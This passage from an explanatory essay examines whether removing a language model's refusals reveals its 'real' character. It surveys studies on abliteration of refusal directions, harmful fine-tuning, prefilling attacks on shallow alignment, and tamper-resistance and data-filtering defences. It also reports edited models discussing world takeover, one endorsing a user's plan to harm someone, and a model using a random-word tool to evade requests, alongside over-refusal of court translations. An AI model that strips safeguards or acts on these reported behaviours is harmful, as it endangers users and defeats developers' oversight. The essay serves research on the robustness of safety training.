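| Harmful, own direction erased | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction erased | – | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | – | 85% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the standard chat model, which suggests that post-training created a new mechanism for controlling refusal. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that the base model's directions for truth and falsehood worked about as well in the later versions as those versions' own directions.

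The base model's refusal direction made the fine-tuned version refuse most harmless requests, so something had carried over from the base model. But erasing the fine-tuned version's own direction left 79% of its refusals in place, so the large effect seen in the standard chat model doesn't generalize, even to all models built from the same base.

Reblitz-Richardson traced the same development through the published versions of Olmo 3. The directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pre-training, and post-training changed them only moderately. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, about twice what he would expect by chance. The similarity didn't rise over the later part of pre-training.

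In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found more continuity between base and chat models. Du and colleagues and Joad and colleagues both report their finding that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model, which Joad and colleagues take to suggest that post-training amplifies existing machinery. This finding and the previous one can both be true. A base model that has learned how assistants decline could respond to the chat model's refusal signal even if it rarely produces that signal itself. The base model's own "refusal direction" may also be poorly named. Researchers compute it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and in a model that refuses only a fifth of the harmful ones, the difference probably reflects the requests' content more than refusal.

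Pre-training seems to teach a model to recognise harm and to know that assistants sometimes refuse, while post-training connects the two much more reliably, partly through a control that the base model barely had. The fact that refusals come from training doesn't settle whether they can express unwillingness, just as the fact that parents instilled an interest in their child doesn't settle whether the interest is the child's own.

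The refusal direction can't settle whether models have preferences either, because the experiments that identified it counted phrases that decline a request. A model might be averse to harmful tasks but use those phrases only when it has no alternative. Erasing the direction might then remove the phrases and leave the aversion. To find out, researchers could let a model choose between a harmful task and a harmless one, before and after erasing its refusal direction, and have it carry out the one it chose. If it still chose the harmless task as often as before, the direction would have controlled how the model declines but not what it prefers.

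## What changes when refusals are removed, and what stays

Many people think that an uncensored model shows what the original was really like underneath. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers added refusals on top of a model that was already complete.
2. Removing the refusals leaves everything else as it was.
3. So whatever the altered model does shows its real character.

An uncensored model may behave differently from the original for reasons other than lost inhibitions. Alcohol, for example, impairs coordination as well as lowering inhibitions. A drunk guest who insults his host is therefore not necessarily saying what he really thinks, although people tend to assume he is, and they reason about uncensored models in the same way. Researchers can look for other effects of removing refusals by giving both models the same tasks.

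### What else post-training added

Refusals do mostly come late: Olmo 3's base model has only a faint forerunner of the finished model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the finished model's activations vary very little along this direction, so refusal occupies a part of activation space that not much else uses. When he erased the direction, refusals of his test requests fell from 25% to zero, and the model's score for moral judgement changed by only two points. In Olmo 3, refusal does look like a part that someone could unscrew. (It looks less like one in Llama 3.1 8B, where the same operation also damaged moral judgement.)

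But the post-training that added refusals also made the model take turns in a conversation, answer questions, and sound cheerful. If refusals aren't part of a model's character because they came late in training, then the cheerful helpfulness that an uncensored model keeps isn't part of its character either.

Removing a chat model's refusals doesn't turn it back into the base model. When Du and colleagues erased the refusal direction in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, it refused harmful requests far less often than the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Someone who thinks a model's real character is whatever came before post-training would need to study the base model instead.

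Other effects of post-training also remain. In Olmo 3, the directions that represent moral content rotated by about 40 degrees while the model was learning from example replies, then stopped moving, and erasing the refusal direction doesn't reverse that rotation.

### Working for a criminal court

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings often describe rape or child abuse in detail, and some models either refuse to process them or attach warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 translation and summary requests from 100 of the most disturbing passages in public rulings. They edited Llama 3.3 70B to remove its refusals and compared the edited model with the original.

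| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Refusals on court documents | 6.8% | 0% |
| Warnings added to court documents | 7.9% | 5.1% |

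They also report that refusals of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous fell to zero, from 3.6%. (The corresponding entry in their results is a change of 0.0, which could also mean that nothing changed.)

Three of the four ability scores moved by less than a point, so the edit didn't badly damage the model. The 7.1-point fall on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss, because Wollschläger and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall in all seven models they checked. TruthfulQA's questions tend to suggest a popular but false answer. A model that is less inclined to refuse requests may also be less inclined to contradict what a question suggests, although Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't test this.

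A loss measured in an edited model could come from the missing refusals or from clumsy editing. *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost?* discusses an edited model that 216,000 people had downloaded although its maker had used a crude method. To tell which caused a loss in that model, someone would have to edit the same original more carefully and run the tests again.

The method used to remove a model's refusals affects how much the model will do. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested someone else's edited version of the same Llama model, and it complied with 82.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 55.5% for theirs. This 27-point difference between two versions of the same model is a problem for the idea that an uncensored model displays the original's real willingness to cause harm.

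The summaries fit the popular view better. An AI judge found that the original model had left out or softened explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, and the edited model in only 3.7%. These figures are rough, because judges often disagreed about what counts as softening and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. But the researchers also read some of the output and found that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the edited model kept. Here the edit does seem to have released an ability the model already had, to summarise a ruling in full. Writing a full summary of a rape case doesn't show approval of rape, though, so this result is evidence only about the model's abilities.

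Nearly two-thirds of the warnings also remained. When the edited model translated a passage, it sometimes still remarked that the passage was disturbing. Unedited models can also warn without refusing. Gemma 4 refused only 0.2% of translations but attached a warning to 26.5%. So removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove the rest of a model's caution about the same material.

### Tasks with nothing to refuse

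Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task that, unlike work with court documents, gives a model nothing to refuse. The task was to bet on whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the coming week. He used two models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, and an edited version of each. All four played the research director of an investment fund and read the same briefs on 60 Warsaw-listed companies in each of 18 weeks. The four models made every bet five times each, 21,600 bets in total, and never refused.

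Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a steady difference between a model and its edited version would reflect inclination rather than skill. The edited versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen, but this didn't make them better investors. The market's rise of about 15% over the period can't explain the gap, because the original and edited models had identical information. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen).

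Each model also had to state its confidence and write a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. Both edited models wrote longer confessions with fewer words of doubt. In Qwen, doubt words fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. Stated confidence, on a 0-to-1 scale, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma.

Fafuła thinks these results rule out simple disinhibition, the idea that an uncensored model says more freely what the original was already inclined to say. The original models never refused a call, so no refusals were hiding their views about shares. Disinhibition should also make every model more confident, but the two models' confidence moved in opposite directions.

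The argument from the absence of refusals is stronger than the argument from confidence. It shows that the edit affected more than refusals, which is enough to undermine the claim that everything else stays the same. The argument from confidence rests partly on a change of 0.008 in Gemma's confidence, which is statistically detectable but tiny. The share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

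On a looser version of disinhibition, the refusal direction may carry a general caution, so that removing it makes a model both more willing to help with crimes and more optimistic about shares. The shared rise in optimism would fit this quite well. But it would not show that the optimistic bets are the model's real ones, because caution is as much a part of how the original model assesses a company's prospects as anything else in the network.

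The study has other limits. It is a draft by a single author, it covers one task in Polish, and both edited models came from the same supplier, who hasn't fully published the method. Only the rise in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had preregistered. He had also predicted a fall in very low confidence but found no meaningful one, and he settled his list of doubt words after collecting the data. He didn't compare the edited models with ones edited along a random direction, so any similar-sized change to the weights might have shifted the bets.

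Uncensored models downloaded from the internet can also differ from the originals by accident, which can distort comparisons between them. Fafuła had to throw out his first run of the edited Gemma because the model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions. An earlier pilot had suggested that edited models lose their doubts altogether, but the finding disappeared when he repeated the work with models stored in the same numerical format.

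*What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* describes an informal experiment with Gemma 4 31B and a version edited to remove refusals. In each trial, two copies of the same model talked to each other for up to 50 turns. When the opening message offered them complete freedom, both versions tended to drift into much the same loop of blissful farewells. If refusals had been hiding a different character, one might expect it to show in these conversations. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still tell the two versions' conversations apart about 80% of the time.

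The versions differed more when the opening message suggested doing harm. The original soon raised safety concerns, while the edited version discussed how to take over the world. But one would expect an obliging assistant without refusals to go along with such a suggestion. Without one, the edited version said goodbye at length, like the original.

### Leaving without refusing

A model that has lost its refusals might still be averse to harmful requests, and might show this if it could leave the conversation. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let models leave by calling a software tool, writing a particular word, or answering no when asked, after their reply, whether they wanted to continue. The 1,630 test prompts were mostly harmful requests, with some milder ones such as disgusting topics and appeals for pity.

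Ensign and colleagues tested how often Qwen3 8B and three versions with their refusals removed would leave a conversation. The original left without refusing in about 3% of cases. The edited versions did so in up to 31% of cases, but the rate rose only when models could leave by using a tool or a set word. When the researchers asked directly whether the model wanted to continue, two of the three edited versions chose to leave less often than the original.

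The rise comes partly from how the estimate is calculated. A model that leaves by calling a tool may write nothing else, so Ensign and colleagues couldn't observe whether it would also have refused. They measured refusals in separate runs and multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that editing cuts a model's refusal rate from 80% to zero but the model still leaves 15% of the time. The estimate then rises from 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% to 0.15 × 1 = 15%.

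So the figures don't show that removing Qwen's refusals made it more inclined to leave. But a model can score 31% on this measure only if it leaves at least 31% of the time, so at least one edited version left often, even though it would have answered most of the same prompts if it had no exit. We would expect this if the edit had removed Qwen's usual way of declining but left some of its aversion.

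An incidental result supports this reading. To check the effect of an extra tool by itself, Ensign and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5 7B, a tool that only produced a random word. The model started using it to avoid awkward requests. In one case, it wrote that a random word would let it avoid the issue without giving unwanted details. Models can apparently decline by whatever means they have, so blocking one may not remove the tendency to decline.

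The three exits gave different results, which is a serious problem for this account, since an aversion should show up whichever exit the model has. Ensign and colleagues suggest that models would often leave the same conversations in which they refuse, so an edit aimed at refusals may also make them less likely to leave, at least when someone asks a direct question. In her post about the study, Ensign adds that the result may be a quirk of Qwen3 8B and that one of the three edited versions had received further training. The researchers also told the models that leaving wouldn't affect the current conversation, so these are stated preferences.

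A model may often leave conversations without objecting to anything. The small model Hermes 3 3B chose to leave 59% of 59 neutral conversations when the question mentioned leaving first, but only 11% when it mentioned continuing first. A larger model trained on the same data had no such tendency. Ensign and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the small model's training.

*What Drives LLM Bail?*, a follow-up on Gemma 3 12B, tested whether leaving conversations and refusing requests share a mechanism inside the model. The two behaviors could largely be controlled separately. Steering with one internal feature changed how often Gemma left but barely affected refusals, while steering with an adjusted refusal direction changed refusals but barely affected leaving. This fits the idea that a model can still tend to leave after its refusals are removed.

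But the feature that made Gemma leave was most active on formal explanations, such as definitions and policy documents, rather than on expressions of distress. Gemma left more than twice as often when asked to explain its choice, and half as often when forbidden to explain it. Perhaps a model that has to justify itself writes what a responsible assistant would say about a harmful conversation, and leaving follows naturally from that. But the study used only the direct question, and the edited Qwen models left more often with the other two exits, so its findings can't explain their behaviour.

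Ensign and colleagues also interviewed edited models about imaginary situations. The models tended to describe themselves as tools and to defer to the user's autonomy. One supported a user's plan to hurt someone, then added, "I also support the victim's right to safety, dignity, and freedom from harm." This sounds more like a polite assistant that tries to please everyone and can't refuse than a cruel character exposed by the edit.

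### Models retrained to comply

Retraining gives a model new examples of how to behave, which editing alone does not, so a retrained model's behaviour is harder to trace to the original. A well-known example is *R1 1776*, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. It is a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, retrained to remove what Perplexity calls Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to the directory There's An AI For That, the training material consisted of about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics.

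Perplexity objected to the original R1's answers as well as its refusals. According to eWeek, the company found that R1 either refused to answer a sensitive question or took the Chinese government's side. Removing only the refusals would presumably have led R1 to answer more questions, but many of the answers might still have followed the government's line. The fact that this line survived the edit would be little reason to call it the model's real opinion.

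Perplexity's training of R1 1776 changed the model's answers as well as its refusals. The company tested the model on over 1,000 questions, with human annotators and AI judges rating how often it evaded them or gave sanitised answers, and it says that scores in mathematics and reasoning didn't drop. Perplexity also describes the model as unbiased and factual, but a test for evasion can't confirm that, because a model can answer every question directly and still be biased.

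If R1 1776 criticises the Chinese government, Perplexity's examples may have taught it to, or R1 may have already learned the same facts and arguments from its original training text. Both probably contribute, because 40,000 prompts can't have taught it everything it knows about Chinese history. Researchers could learn more by asking about sensitive subjects outside the 300 topics, or by comparing R1 1776 with a version of R1 that was edited but not retrained. Without such a comparison, its opinions are weak evidence of what R1 was inclined to say before Perplexity retrained it.

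A model trained on examples of complying with every request may learn to comply, but also to write in a certain tone, skip warnings, or write as a character who doesn't care about consequences. Narrow examples can clearly affect the whole persona, since training on insecure code made models produce statements about wanting to harm people. When a model trained to comply produces something vicious, its training examples are an obvious possible cause.

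### A want, a habit or an output

An edited model is good evidence of what knowledge the original network contained. If the edited model can explain how to make a poison without training on any new text, the original already had that knowledge. Comparing the two models also shows what the refusal direction did, since that is the main thing the editor changed. But neither kind of evidence shows which model is the real one, because both are assistants and one has had part of its network disabled.

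A model whose refusals have been removed may have lost a phrase, a habit or a want. Suppose a vegetarian stops saying "no, thank you" when her friends offer her meat. If she takes the plate but leaves the meat on it, she has lost only the phrase. If she used to turn meat down out of routine and now eats it, she has lost a habit. If she used to read labels and pick restaurants to avoid meat, and no longer bothers, she has lost a want.

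Edited models help with requests that the originals refused, rather than just dropping the apology and giving useless answers. The model for the Swiss court translated the documents and gave real help with many harmful requests that the original had turned down. The original had a stable disposition to decline such requests, which is a preference in the thin sense used for task choices, and the edited model largely lacks it.

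"Habit" seems to describe that disposition best. It was a learned link that made a certain kind of reply more likely after a certain kind of request. Wuhrmann and colleagues gave five unedited models every request three times. About 6% of the requests drew a refusal or a warning all three times, while about 13% did so only once or twice. A person with a firm objection to translating such passages would presumably object every time.

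The habit of refusing does respond to context. Telling the original Llama that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of requests, with no change to its weights. A longer message that explicitly permitted it to reproduce disturbing material reduced refusals only moderately. If the model had been weighing reasons, as a doctor does when discussing overdoses with a colleague but not with a stranger, explicit permission should have had the larger effect. The model may just have been picking up cues about what kind of assistant it was.

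Edited models can have lost a want along with their refusals only if the original models had one. The best evidence that they did comes from behaviour other than refusing. Claude models avoid harmful tasks when they can choose another, and the models tested by Zhou and Ackerman wrote worse essays when winning would have funded something harmful. Neither experiment included an edited model. If an edited model still wrote worse essays for a harmful sponsor, the aversion would have remained after the refusals were removed. The Qwen models that kept leaving conversations are a hint that it might, but they did so with only two of the three exits.

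## How easily refusal is lost, and what that shows

If refusing is a learned habit, how easily a model loses it might show how ingrained it is. A behaviour's robustness depends on how much the model can be altered before losing it, and how much that alteration damages the rest of the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the rating of safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks.

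The loss of ability matters because anyone can stop a model from refusing by damaging it until it writes nonsense. So Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an alteration as successful in *TamperBench* only if the model helps with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. When they dropped the second condition, one Qwen3 model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%, so its help would be of little use even if it no longer refused.

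It also matters whether someone changes the weights or only talks to the model. A user who argues, pleads or disguises a request leaves the weights unchanged for the next conversation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that many of these methods work on both open and closed models, but only open models allow direct changes to the weights. Some companies offer fine-tuning services for closed models, so this division is not strict.

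### Small amounts of further training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a service of this kind to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then responded to nearly any harmful instruction. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. The altered models also complied with kinds of request that the new examples hadn't covered.

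More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A school that fine-tuned a chatbot to tutor its pupils could make it less safe without knowing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to avoid harm.

The size of this side effect varies a lot. In a later study, a different team led by Qi trained a Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. A Gemma model's rate barely changed after either kind of training.

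### The first few words

In that later study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusals are so easy to lose because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The Llama 2 chat model began its answers to 96.1% of their 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like that, a refusal is the natural way to continue, and even a base model has learned this from ordinary text.

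The researchers tested this by supplying the opening words of the reply. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply, but to 2.1% when the reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So a developer could make a base model look nearly as safe as a finished chat model by changing only how its answers begin.

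To see whether safety training had done something like this, the researchers took harmful answers written by another model and compared the probabilities that the chat and base models gave at each token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which sums p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. As a made-up example, suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the start of the answer, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the probabilities later in the answer are 0.55 and 0.45 for the chat model and 0.5 each for the base model, the divergence is only 0.005. In the real models, too, the difference was much larger in the first few tokens than later.

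A small change at the start of an answer can therefore have a large effect. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins in a certain way multiplied by the probability that it goes on from there to give the harmful answer. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the model gives the harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts. If the first probability rises to 0.8 and the second stays the same, it does so 72% of the time.

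This is roughly what happened when Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most, and after six updates to the weights the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the first five tokens much, the final rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. That is good evidence that much of the loss of refusal depended on changes to the opening words. The penalty is a useful defence only for a company that runs the training itself, since people with their own copy of the weights can leave it out.

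Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so a model that always opens with an apology is never penalised for what it would have written if it had started to answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard safety training method still faded after the opening tokens. Training in stages suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

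The model still represents harm once its answer is under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the activations there. Harmful content became easier to detect there the further the answer had gone, although the answer's own tokens carried a much weaker signal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and the link between the two is mostly what fades after the first few words.

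### Newer models

Hossain and colleagues tried nine ways of altering 21 open models, including five that other researchers had specially trained to resist. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it helped. For every model, at least one alteration raised the average score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on the test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but two larger ones were about as easy to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in November 2026 and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

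### Longer refusals

If refusals are fragile because they are short and all alike, developers could train models to refuse at greater length. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models this way in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. For 4,289 harmful requests, they wrote replies that gave a neutral overview of the topic, then declined, then gave an ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful. They then removed each model's refusal direction, in both the retrained models and the originals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had described this direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

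| Model | Refusals left, original | Refusals left, longer refusals | Change in MMLU, original | Change in MMLU, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | −1.3 | −5.2 |

Abu Shairah and colleagues think the longer replies spread refusal over more of the activation space and made it "more intertwined with general model functionality". The edit damaged two of the models more than it damaged their originals, as we would expect if they are right. After the edit, only 89.1% of the Llama model's replies were also coherent. But the larger Qwen model kept nearly all its refusals, and its MMLU score fell less than its original's did. Its refusals had apparently become harder to remove without becoming much more entangled with its knowledge.

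The refusal figures may be slightly too high, because the AI judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply usually counts as safe. The researchers also tested only one kind of edit. Spreading refusal out to defeat that edit may not protect refusal from further training, which can change many directions at once.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tried a different way of making refusal deeper, by training the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it only 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. Its general usefulness hardly changed. Further training on harmful examples could still remove its refusals, though often less completely than in the original model.

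Both experiments suggest that refusal is narrow partly because of how developers teach it. A model can learn to refuse in a way that survives one particular edit, or to stop partway through an answer, so refusals don't have to be as easy to remove as they are in ordinary chat models.

### Training against tampering

A more ambitious approach is to simulate attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced one such method, called TAR. In its main version, the developer first scrambles the activations that dangerous subjects produce, so that the model can't use what it knows about them. The developer then simulates attempts to restore that knowledge and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the protection survived hundreds of further training steps (updates to the weights). They tested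 some attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then repeated the tests of TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, on the models that their developers had released. Small changes to the test, such as presenting the training examples in another order, could make either defence fail. The original test of RepNoise had involved no randomness, so it had in effect tried one attack once, which is weak evidence that the defence would withstand others.

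Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on their ability test, before any tampering, from about 45% to about 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. They rebuilt seven defences in all, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One of them, with carefully tuned settings, cut the harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 in a Qwen3 model.

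These results suggest that post-training tends to leave the ability to comply in place, though they don't show that a lasting refusal is impossible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If that is right, a few examples can undo refusals because they only have to make the model more likely to give an answer it could already write.

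### Leaving out the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous information in the first place, so that removing their refusals would not expose it. They filtered out text about biology that someone might misuse, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents. They then tested the models on questions about relatively harmless biology, as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

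The filtered models did badly on these questions, scoring at chance on one version of the test, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best post-training defences had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened those defences but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

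The protection fails if someone supplies the information. The filtered models did well when a question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding another defence, which disrupts the processing of dangerous material, helped against this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied information. They concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much for a determined attacker, and they expect that finding good training material would be harder. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models without chat training.

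Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge, while refusal is supposed to hold back knowledge the model has. A model that never learned how to make a poison may still try to give instructions. O'Brien and colleagues think this difference explains why other researchers got worse results when they filtered out toxic text. Models trained without that text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some grasp of abuse to recognise and avoid it.

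They propose that models learn facts and tendencies differently. A precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, so developers can leave those documents out of the training data. Rudeness or an attempt to comply needs no precise knowledge, so a network can pick it up from almost anywhere. This difference also helps explain why ten examples could remove a habit of refusing while millions of tokens barely restored a missing body of knowledge, although the two experiments used very different models and tests.

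### Was the refusal ever the model's own?

One could argue that if a single edit can remove a model's refusals, they were never really its own, because real convictions don't disappear so easily.

Small physical changes sometimes alter a person's character. Suppose a cautious man starts taking a new medicine, gambles away his savings within a month, and becomes cautious again when he stops taking it. Nobody would say that his caution had never been his. If a small stroke leaves a gentle woman short-tempered, her doctors may learn something about how her brain is arranged, but the change doesn't show that her gentleness was fake.

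Persuasion differs from the medicine and the stroke, which changed the person who had the disposition. Suppose a man swears he will never sell his family's house, and a stranger talks him into it in ten minutes by offering slightly more than it is worth. We would reasonably doubt that he was ever very attached to it, because attachment should have led him to refuse such an offer.

Editing a model's weights is much more like the stroke. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, but it resembles the medicine more than the offer, because training on the examples makes a different answer more likely without giving the model a reason to change its answer. Pressure within a conversation leaves the weights unchanged and tests the disposition they produce. A model that complies as soon as a user insists never had much of a disposition to refuse, but one that complies because the user has disguised the request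 may be more like a pharmacist who has accepted a forged prescription.

The argument from fragility also applies to compliance, because small interventions can produce refusals as well as remove them. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and a few words of apology stopped most of a base model's harmful answers. If any behavior that an edit can easily change was never the model's own, then an uncensored model's willingness to help with crimes isn't its own either. So the argument doesn't support the idea that removing refusals reveals what the model really wanted.

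A better version of the argument is that the rest of a person's life supports their convictions. A pacifist who lost her objection to war would still have her friends, her memories and her views about cruelty, and these might bring the objection back. A chat model that has lost its refusals doesn't seem to have anything that would restore them. This is a good point about how central refusal is to the model's character, but it doesn't show whether the disposition is real.

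The evidence suggests that the disposition to refuse is real. The original Llama 2 chat model declined nearly all of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues gave it. A disposition can be real without surviving every change to the thing that has it, just as glass is rigid at room temperature even though it softens in a furnace. But the model's disposition was narrower than it looked. It was disposed not to start harmful answers, but it continued more than half of those that someone else had started.

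Whether refusal is central to a model's character depends on what else changes when it is removed. Removing an ordinary chat model's refusals hardly changes most of its ability scores, but those scores don't measure character, and edited models also became more optimistic about shares. Defences such as training on longer refusals can make removal more damaging, but the amount of damage is a poor measure of centrality. A bullet lodged near someone's spine is dangerous to remove, yet it isn't part of who they are. An aversion to harm would be central to a model's character if it also explained which tasks the model chose, what advice it gave and how hard it worked. None of the experiments on these defences tested that.

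A company that keeps its model's weights private can rely on refusals for safety to some extent, if they hold up in conversation and the company controls any further training. A developer that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, however real or central they are. In that case, it can be more dependable for the model to lack dangerous knowledge, at least until someone supplies the facts, though a model that lacks the knowledge isn't thereby unwilling to help. A developer might therefore withhold such knowledge even if it was confident that the model's refusals were real.
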